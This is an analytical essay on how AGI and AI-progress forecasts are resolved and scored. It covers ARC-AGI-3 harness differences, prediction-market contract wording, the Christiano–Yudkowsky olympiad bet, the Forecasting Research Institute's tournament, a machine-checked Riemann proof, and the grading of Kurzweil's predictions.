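The result most relevant to general intelligence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games built by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the foundation used two different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games.

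The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on the effort setting.

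There is a reasonable case for each harness. The case for the adapter is that people remember what they tried a moment ago, and customers can use the features it switches on. In July, OpenAI had argued for the same two features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize wants identical conditions so that it can compare companies fairly. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. On that view, success there is a necessary condition for AGI, and Astra has not yet met it.

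OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that the outlet's own launch report had repeated the comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's 7.8%.

Live Science reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave a score of 98.6% instead of 99.9%. Two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, at different effort settings, and OpenAI discloses that it quotes the best score at any effort. Doing so raises the reported score, but it made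 little difference here because all six adapter scores lie within about three points of each other, while the choice of harness changes the score by 37 points.

ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Even so, the foundation wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no set of games could establish that. The foundation had already warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect result would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the score.

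### Who accepts the claim

Two analysts at the research firm Forrester, Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, classify Astra as an early form of "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, they concede that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. It is hard to call such a system "highly autonomous", as the Charter requires, but it can still count as "competent AGI" under Forrester's classification. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so his opinion cannot have depended on Astra.

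According to Diario TI's summary, the AGI Society concludes that the published evidence does not yet support the claim. It distinguishes abilities that Astra has failed to show from abilities that nobody has tested in a comparable way, so its verdict is closer to "not proven" than to "no". Forrester and the AGI Society could accept every published test result and still disagree, because Forrester grades kinds of AGI while the AGI Society asks whether the evidence is complete.

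Other critics judge the claim by the Charter's standard, which concerns work. Tech Trenches observes that OpenAI did not report a score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, which is closer to the Charter's wording than any other test it runs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also notes that one of the company's economic benchmarks was missing. The omission is at most weak evidence against the claim. GDPval uses one-off tasks, not jobs that people hold for months, so Tech Trenches grants that a high score would not have proved the claim and that a missing score does not refute it.

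Astra's independent results are weaker than its launch figures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below the position its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held. On the firm's general index, OpenAI's table lists Astra at 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If that index measured general intelligence and Astra's score were enough for AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 would also qualify, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen short by no more than 0.3 points.

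Astra's advantage is greater on tasks that require it to act. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor. Business Standard reasonably treats results like these as movement towards the autonomy described in the Charter. But these results don't compare Astra with people doing the same work, so they can't show that it outperforms people.

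### One forecast, several scores

Suppose a forecaster began 2026 by giving a 40% chance to "AGI by the end of 2026" and wrote down no criteria. The table shows her Brier score under several possible resolution rules, assuming the situation after the launch still holds at the end of the year. The 90% threshold is only an example.

| Criterion | Position after the launch | Brier score for 40% |
|---|---|---|
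| A top executive of a leading laboratory claims AGI | Met, on a natural reading of Brockman's personal remark | 0.36 |
| The laboratory itself states that it has achieved AGI | Not met | 0.16 |
| A system satisfies the Charter definition | Not shown, and nobody has the job of ruling | None |
| A model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness | Met | 0.36 |
| A model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness | Not met | 0.16 |
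| Most of a panel of experts agree that AGI exists | No sign of agreement | 0.16 |

A sceptic who had said 5% would score 0.90 on each criterion that is met and 0.0025 on each that is not. The forecaster who said 40% therefore does better than the sceptic if the question is resolved by an executive's claim or the adapter score, and worse if it is resolved by a company statement, the Standard score or expert agreement.

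Writing the criterion in advance helps only if it covers the detail that turns out to matter. "A model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have looked precise when the benchmark came out in March, but after September a resolver would have to choose between two official scores. The Charter row is hard to resolve for a different reason, which is that nobody has run a proper comparison with human workers. A resolver who treats anything unproven as a no would give the forecaster 0.16, while one who requires the comparison would have to leave the question open until somebody ran it.

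### Contracts on an announcement

Some prediction markets avoid defining AGI by asking only whether OpenAI will announce it. They differ over who has to speak and how plainly.

The Kalshi contract *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, listed by the crypto wallet Solflare, pays out "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI", with OpenAI as the source for the outcome. In April 2026 its prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Solflare also lists a companion contract, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, which has stricter rules on wording. The announcement must be official and "explicitly state" that the company has achieved AGI or something equivalent, and phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. But any company qualifies if its existence is verifiable and two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances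 or profile, so a small firm seeking publicity could settle the contract.

For 2025, the rival exchange Polymarket used broader terms, which the data site Struct reproduces. An announcement by "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" was enough, and a consensus of credible reporting could also resolve the market. A Manifold market, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, went further and accepted a claim by a top executive, such as Altman or Brockman.

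If each market's wording had covered 3 September 2026, Brockman's remarks would probably have produced a yes on Manifold, since he was a named executive who said he thought "we're there". They would not have met Kalshi's any-company rule, because he was speaking for himself and did not officially state that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Polymarket's wording could have supported either answer, because a company president is plausibly an official representative, but Brockman had declined to make a formal declaration and the press disagreed about what he had claimed. Polymarket's contract for 2026 also relies on several sources and has no rule for breaking a tie between them, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

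Earlier contracts had been easier to settle. Yes shares in Polymarket's 2025 contract, which would have paid a dollar, last traded at a tenth of a cent. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* resolved no on 8 August 2025. Before 2026 began, The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% for that year on Kalshi and Polymarket, and Polymarket's contract stood at 12% in June. No price or resolution is documented for any of these contracts after the launch. The only later reference is a Benzinga headline of 7 September, *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026), which promised to reveal what bettors expected OpenAI to announce before 2027. The notice that carried the headline gave no figure.

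The Microsoft contract had also affected these bets. One trader in the Manifold market for 2025 thought the $100 billion condition would keep OpenAI from declaring AGI for years, and another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI. If the first trader was right, the April amendment should have made an announcement more likely without any change in the technology. Prices from two exchanges show no such rise, but they are too sparse to rule one out.

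Even an undisputed announcement might not show that AGI had arrived. Suppose a trader in April gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027. She thought there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI if it arrived, and a 10% chance that it would do so if AGI did not arrive. Her probability of an announcement would be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is the Kalshi price. Only 0.06 of that 0.15 is the probability that AGI arrives and OpenAI announces it, so after winning a bet on the announcement, she should still think there was a 60% chance that AGI had not arrived.

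## Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal as a test of long-range views

A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder to dispute than a claim of AGI. The olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils attempt six problems over two days. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent AI risk researchers, were arguing about how AI would develop over decades, and they looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and which would be settled within a few years. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress in areas where many people were working, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt changes and thought the future was hard to predict. They chose the question of whether an AI would win gold by 2025.

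### The terms

Christiano set out both forecasts in a forum post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in at least one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and specified how to decide which problem was hardest. Yudkowsky's number was "at least 16%", which he had reached quickly by doubling a Metaculus forecast of about 8% mentioned in the discussion. Christiano invited him to raise it and later treated it as exactly 16%.

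The two men forecast slightly different things. Yudkowsky first gave his number for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest for AI systems, then noticed that it required the program to be open source before the first day of the olympiad. He thought such a condition could make a forecast false even if the capability existed, so he restated his forecast to cover whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano kept the challenge's time limits and required the AI to exist before the olympiad in July.

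Christiano offered "1 bit of epistemic credit" rather than money if an AI won gold. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit.

Before the result was known, he also wrote down how a gold medal would change his long-range forecasts, which few forecasters do. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and that of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in what AI can do, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies that he considered a gold medal twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't.

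### The result in July 2025

Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 that its AI had reached a silver-medal standard, which earned neither man any credit under Christiano's terms. A year later OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

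Forum participants briefly disagreed about whether OpenAI's announcement was enough to settle the bet. One thought it did not yet meet the bet's standards, though it came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it clearly met his wording about technical capability. The open-source condition would have ruled out an unreleased model, so Yudkowsky's early objection to that condition mattered.

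Christiano had already promised, in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, to concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The market's title set the deadline at the end of 2025, so a model built in the autumn could have met the title's condition but not Christiano's. In the end the difference didn't matter. The market resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, which is about as good a resolution as a forecast can get because he was on the losing side.

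It is less clear whether the medal showed much progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, the same two models would have missed gold. Christiano had expected luck to play a part. He thought AI was fairly likely to get an easy set of problems in at least one of four olympiads, and this accounted for most of his 8%.

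### What a factor of two is worth

Christiano's Brier score, the squared error of his forecast, is (1 − 0.08)² = 0.846, and Yudkowsky's is (1 − 0.16)² = 0.706. Lower is better, so Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but someone who knew nothing about AI or mathematics and said 50% would have beaten both with a score of 0.25. If no AI had won gold, both forecasts would have looked excellent, with scores of 0.006 for Christiano and 0.026 for Yudkowsky.

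Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that the other forecaster had, 0.16 against 0.08, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favor of his view. A reader who began at even odds between the two world views, and took each number as what that view implies, should now give Yudkowsky's view a 67% chance of being the better one. To reach 20 to 1, or about 95%, she would need Yudkowsky to win four more independent questions like this one, because four doublings give only 16 to 1 and five give 32 to 1.

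But five wins in a row would be very unlikely even if Yudkowsky's numbers were exactly right. An event with a 16% chance usually doesn't happen, and each time it doesn't, the evidence shifts about an eighth of a bit back towards Christiano. If Yudkowsky's 16% is correct, a question of this kind shifts the evidence towards him by only 0.05 bits on average (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131). Reaching 20 to 1 in his favour takes 4.3 bits, or about 87 independent questions. If Christiano's 8% is correct, reaching 20 to 1 in Christiano's favour would take about 106 questions.

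Even 2 to 1 may be too large a shift toward Yudkowsky. One participant in the forum discussion would have increased his relative weight by only about 5%, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, whereas readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and he thought the question had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving.

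Suppose a reader thinks there is only an even chance that the two numbers reflect the two world views, and that otherwise both views imply about a 12% chance of gold. Yudkowsky's view then implies a 14% chance overall and Christiano's implies 10%. The ratio is 1.4 to 1, so a gold medal should raise her credence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 58%.

People tend to shift their views further than that once they know how things turned out. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, students read about other people's decisions under uncertainty. In one case, a doctor operates on a man with a heart condition although 8% of patients die from the operation. Students who read that the man lived rated the doctor's thinking more highly than those who read that he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Psychologists call this outcome bias. When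 asked, most students said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

In the surgery case, the students knew the risk the doctor faced, so they learned nothing more about his reasoning from the patient's death. But nobody knew the true chance of an olympiad gold, so the result is evidence about who had estimated it better. The bias is in giving that evidence too much weight. A reader who goes from 50% to 90% confidence in Yudkowsky's view because an AI won gold has treated evidence that favors his view 2 to 1 as if it favored it 9 to 1.

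### A tournament built to compare short and long forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect many such comparisons at once. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasts differed between two wordings of transformative AI, ran from June to October with 169 participants. They first forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, then worked through a four-stage process in teams. According to Hadshar, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the near future well held distinctive views about the distant future.

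By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises how the forecasts fared. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
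|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Christiano's 8% was therefore close to the experts' forecast and more than three times the superforecasters'. Comparing Yudkowsky's 16% with the superforecasters' forecast would have given odds of 7 to 1 in his favor.

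If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the last column, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the questions are far from independent, because the same advances in language models improved results on all of them. At the other extreme, reaching the least likely milestone would guarantee reaching the other three. The chance of reaching all four would then be 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The true ratio lies at an unknown point between these two.

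Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Among the superforecaster and expert groups, the most and least accurate were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended trends.

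Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Assuming that new technology arrives sooner than forecasters expect would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made these climate forecasts worse.

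### Whether short-term skill carries over

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimated probability of catastrophe by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in their views about long-term risk. These results therefore don't help settle the argument about AI risk by appeal to the best short-term forecasters.

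This is weak evidence that no connection exists. With at most 169 people, only a correlation above about 0.15 can be distinguished from chance. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller. If this halved the correlation, a true value of 0.25 would appear as about 0.13, which the institute could easily have missed. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons, and someone might forecast AI well but hydrogen badly.

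On the AI questions alone, experts forecast the benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters and also expected advanced AI sooner. Asked when a single system would meet four requirements much like those in Metaculus's two checklists, but without the model car, experts gave a median date of 2046 and superforecasters 2060. This compares only two groups, so it is hardly more informative than comparing two people. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

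Forecasts over decades are rarely tested directly because somebody has to keep the records and wait. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, had such records. His earlier research on political experts mostly concerned events one to five years ahead, and found that specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields. *Long range subjective probability*, which he later wrote with colleagues, examined estimates that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 of how likely certain countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

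So short-term results gave some information about long-term ones in that study, which is more encouraging than the 2022 tournament. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose variables that change slowly. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any 25-year period, so a forecaster who mostly expects no change will do well. Transformative AI has no past frequency to use as a guide, and expecting little change in AI has recently worked badly.

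### The record since 2022

Other forecasts from the same years also underestimated AI progress. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which results on benchmarks including MATH fell in the far upper tail of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. In a review of more recent forecasts, Todd finds the same pattern continuing to 2026.

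In summer 2026, forecasters considered a much harder milestone, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, leading human forecasters and AI forecasting systems gave AI a 5% chance. That figure was plausible, since one solution in about 26 years is a rate of roughly 4% a year for solvers of any kind.

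Two claims followed within months. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes it as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, so anyone resolving a forecast would first have to check that the prize covers it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

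Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. So even in mathematics, a forecast's criterion can be met without the target event having happened. That mismatch is unusually easy to rule out here, because the statement is short and mathematicians already agree on what it means.

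The checks went quickly. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checking programs on a copy of the proof separated from Alpöge's source files, in case those contained malicious code. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished further technical checks, and that the proof had passed all the main ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

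Human understanding of the proof is still missing. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him. But he said he does not yet understand why the result is true.

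### When the Millennium question should resolve

The 5% forecast can score very well or very badly, depending on what counts as solving the problem. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says the Clay Institute will consider a prize only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it.

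| What counts as solving the problem | When the Riemann proof meets it | Brier score for 5% "in 2026" |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publicly releases a claimed proof | 20 November 2026 | 0.9025 |
| Independent groups certify a machine-checked proof | 21 November 2026 | 0.9025 |
| A qualifying outlet publishes the proof | Probably 2027 or later | 0.0025 |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | Late 2028 at the earliest | 0.0025 |

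The first rule is too loose, since anybody can release a claimed proof. The last would have made the question pointless, because no solution that first appeared in 2026 could win the prize that year. A forecaster who read the question that way should have said almost 0%, so those who said 5% presumably had an earlier stage in mind.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "had been found and formally verified" but does not declare the problem solved. It says its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and defends an unhurried evaluation. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge would receive the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted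 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The institute's delay makes sense for a prize meant to reward human understanding. Machine checking is a better test for a forecast of what AI can do, provided that independent experts also confirm the statement being proved. A resolver could wait for the certificate and then date the answer to the day of the announcement, as Metaculus does with its questions on general AI. She would still need a rule about credit, because Alpöge chose the general approach and Claude supplied crucial steps. "AI solves a Millennium problem" is a natural description of that, but it would be false to add "without human help".

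### One error or many

Some experts see nothing wrong with forecasters' record on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they argue that even good forecasters will sometimes miss, and that AI abilities all tend to advance together. Forecasters may therefore have made one large error about 2022 to 2026 that affected every question, and they may do better in future.

Correlation between the tournament's four AI questions makes the superforecasters' misses less damning. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four milestones would be reached. If the milestones always came together, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. A sensible forecaster could give a 2.3% chance to something that then happened, though the miss would be embarrassing.

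If milestones are correlated, however, forecasters should also update more when one is reached. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster saw a 10% chance of fast progress, in which case each milestone on a list had a 60% chance, and a 90% chance of slow progress, in which case each had a 2% chance. She would give any one milestone about 8% (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02). Once the first was reached, she should raise her probability of fast progress to 77% and give the next milestone 47%. If she still gave it 8% and it was reached, she could not use correlation to excuse the second error.

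The tournament's participants can use this defence, since they stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. It is much weaker for the people who gave 5% in summer 2026, a year after the olympiad gold and after several years of similar surprises. They may have learned a good deal and still been right to doubt that a Millennium problem would be solved within months. But we can expect forecasts to improve by themselves only if the past errors were bad luck. If forecasters rely too heavily on past frequencies in a field that is speeding up, as other experts suspect, they will keep making these errors until they change their method.

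Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid the November results. That multiplies the odds by about 1.9, nearly the same weight Christiano had planned to give an olympiad gold.

A good record on these questions may also require very little insight. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster instructed to assume fast progress raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. A person who doubled every crowd forecast about AI, as Yudkowsky did with the olympiad, would have beaten the crowd on the medal and on the Riemann hypothesis. On questions where the crowd says 8% and she says 16%, her Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.141 each time the event happens and worse by 0.019 each time it doesn't, so she comes out ahead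 if more than 12% of the events happen. A judge would need to see all her predictions, including those that failed, to distinguish her from someone who understands AI.

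## Grading whole sets of predictions: Kurzweil's lists and AI 2027

Ray Kurzweil, who took one side of the Turing test bet, published long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Once 2009 was over, he graded the first list himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Of 147 predictions, he called 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and he added the first two groups together to claim that 86% were correct. He also objected that critics picked out his misses, such as one who had listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones.

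Grading the whole list prevents that, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another count, in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct.

### What outside graders made of the lists

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. They gave 531 verdicts on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Each volunteer got the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all grade the same ones. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, chose their own statements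 and gave 204 verdicts.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 list, with 34 volunteers giving 3,078 verdicts on 105 statements. The last row of the table uses the percentages in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| List | Who graded it | True or weakly true | In between | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
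| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

For Kurzweil, "in between" means partially correct. For the volunteers, it means that they could not decide.

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" mainly for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, and these account for only 8 of his 86 percentage points. The volunteers also allowed him two extra years, to the end of 2011. Most of the gap must come from how people read the words, what they knew about the technology and how they divided up the text.

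The score depends on how predictions are divided into statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Graded as two statements, this is one false and one true, or 50%, but as a single prediction it is wrong, or at best partially correct. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's results pointed out that splitting can also lower the score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, one wrong idea counts as four errors.

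The volunteers also disagreed with each other. The two groups who graded the 2009 list had almost the same instructions, but their shares of "true" verdicts differed by 12 percentage points. For the 2019 list, the verdicts on a typical statement had a standard deviation of 0.97 on the five-point scale. The standard deviation would be 0 if everybody agreed, 1.4 if the verdicts were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders said "true" and half said "false". All 34 graders agreed on only five statements, which concerned virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance, and they called all five false. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer would rarely have a problem.

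Kurzweil's best reply would be that the volunteers didn't know what was already on sale. He had looked up products for every item, and most of the volunteers presumably hadn't. Showing graders his evidence and asking them to grade again would test this. But knowing more about products would not settle what "typically" or "commonly" means, and some of his own verdicts rely on unusual readings. He counted MP3 players and cameras as portable computers to conclude that most portable computers have no keyboard. His evidence for computers "embedded in clothing" included a jacket with many pockets for gadgets.

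None of these percentages measures foresight, because graders had to ignore how easy a prediction was. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, for example, "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The conclusion about Kurzweil's self-assessment is better supported than the one about his forecasting, since nobody has worked out what share of such predictions would come true by chance.

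Kurzweil didn't attach probabilities to the items either, so they have no Brier scores. If he had given each one 90%, he would score about 0.12 by his own verdicts, counting partially correct items as wrong, and 0.43 by the nine volunteers' verdicts, leaving out the undecided ones. Giving every item 50% would score 0.25, which is worse than his score by his own verdicts but better than his score by the volunteers'.

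### Two readings of one prediction

Kurzweil's twelfth prediction for 2009 begins "Cables are disappearing". In its second sentence, he wrote that the parts of a computer, from screens and printers to mice and microphones, communicate by "short-distance wireless technology".

Kurzweil graded the prediction correct. He stressed that he had written "are disappearing", not "have disappeared", and that people were using Bluetooth and Wi-Fi more and more. On this generous reading, the prediction describes a trend, and it was plainly true in 2009.

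A strict reader would call the prediction false because its second sentence describes how components communicate and has no qualifier such as "increasingly" or "often". In 2009, nearly all displays and many printers, mice and keyboards still had cables. Armstrong, whose own office was full of cables, took a middle position and called the prediction weakly true.

His instructions to the volunteers offer a way to choose between the generous and strict readings. They had to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood and whether that reader could have profited from it, and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt where he was ambiguous. A shopkeeper who read the prediction generously in 1999 and decided to stock wireless mice would have done well. If she had read it strictly and also stopped ordering display cables for 2009, she would have lost customers. This suggests that the prediction's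 first sentence deserves credit and the second doesn't.

Graders could test how charitable they are being by splitting into two equal groups, one judging the statement "most components communicate wirelessly" and the other judging its opposite. If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second called their statement true, the shares would add up to 115%, and the extra 15 points would reflect a readiness to agree with whatever they were shown.

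### A scenario's dates and its authors' beliefs

The predictions in *AI 2027* form a story rather than a list. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates its coding around the start of 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people, by the end of that year.

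AI 2027 presented its scenario as one plausible course of events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that he and his co-authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely for timing and other broad matters. But they also had to choose details such as the AI's specific goals, and he recalled putting the chance of those exact goals at perhaps 10% or 20%.

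The year a forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to arrive can be well before her median, the date by which she gives it an even chance of arriving. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 13% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029. If she wrote a story in which AGI arrives in 2027, she would be describing an outcome to which she gives only an 18% chance.

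The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
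| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

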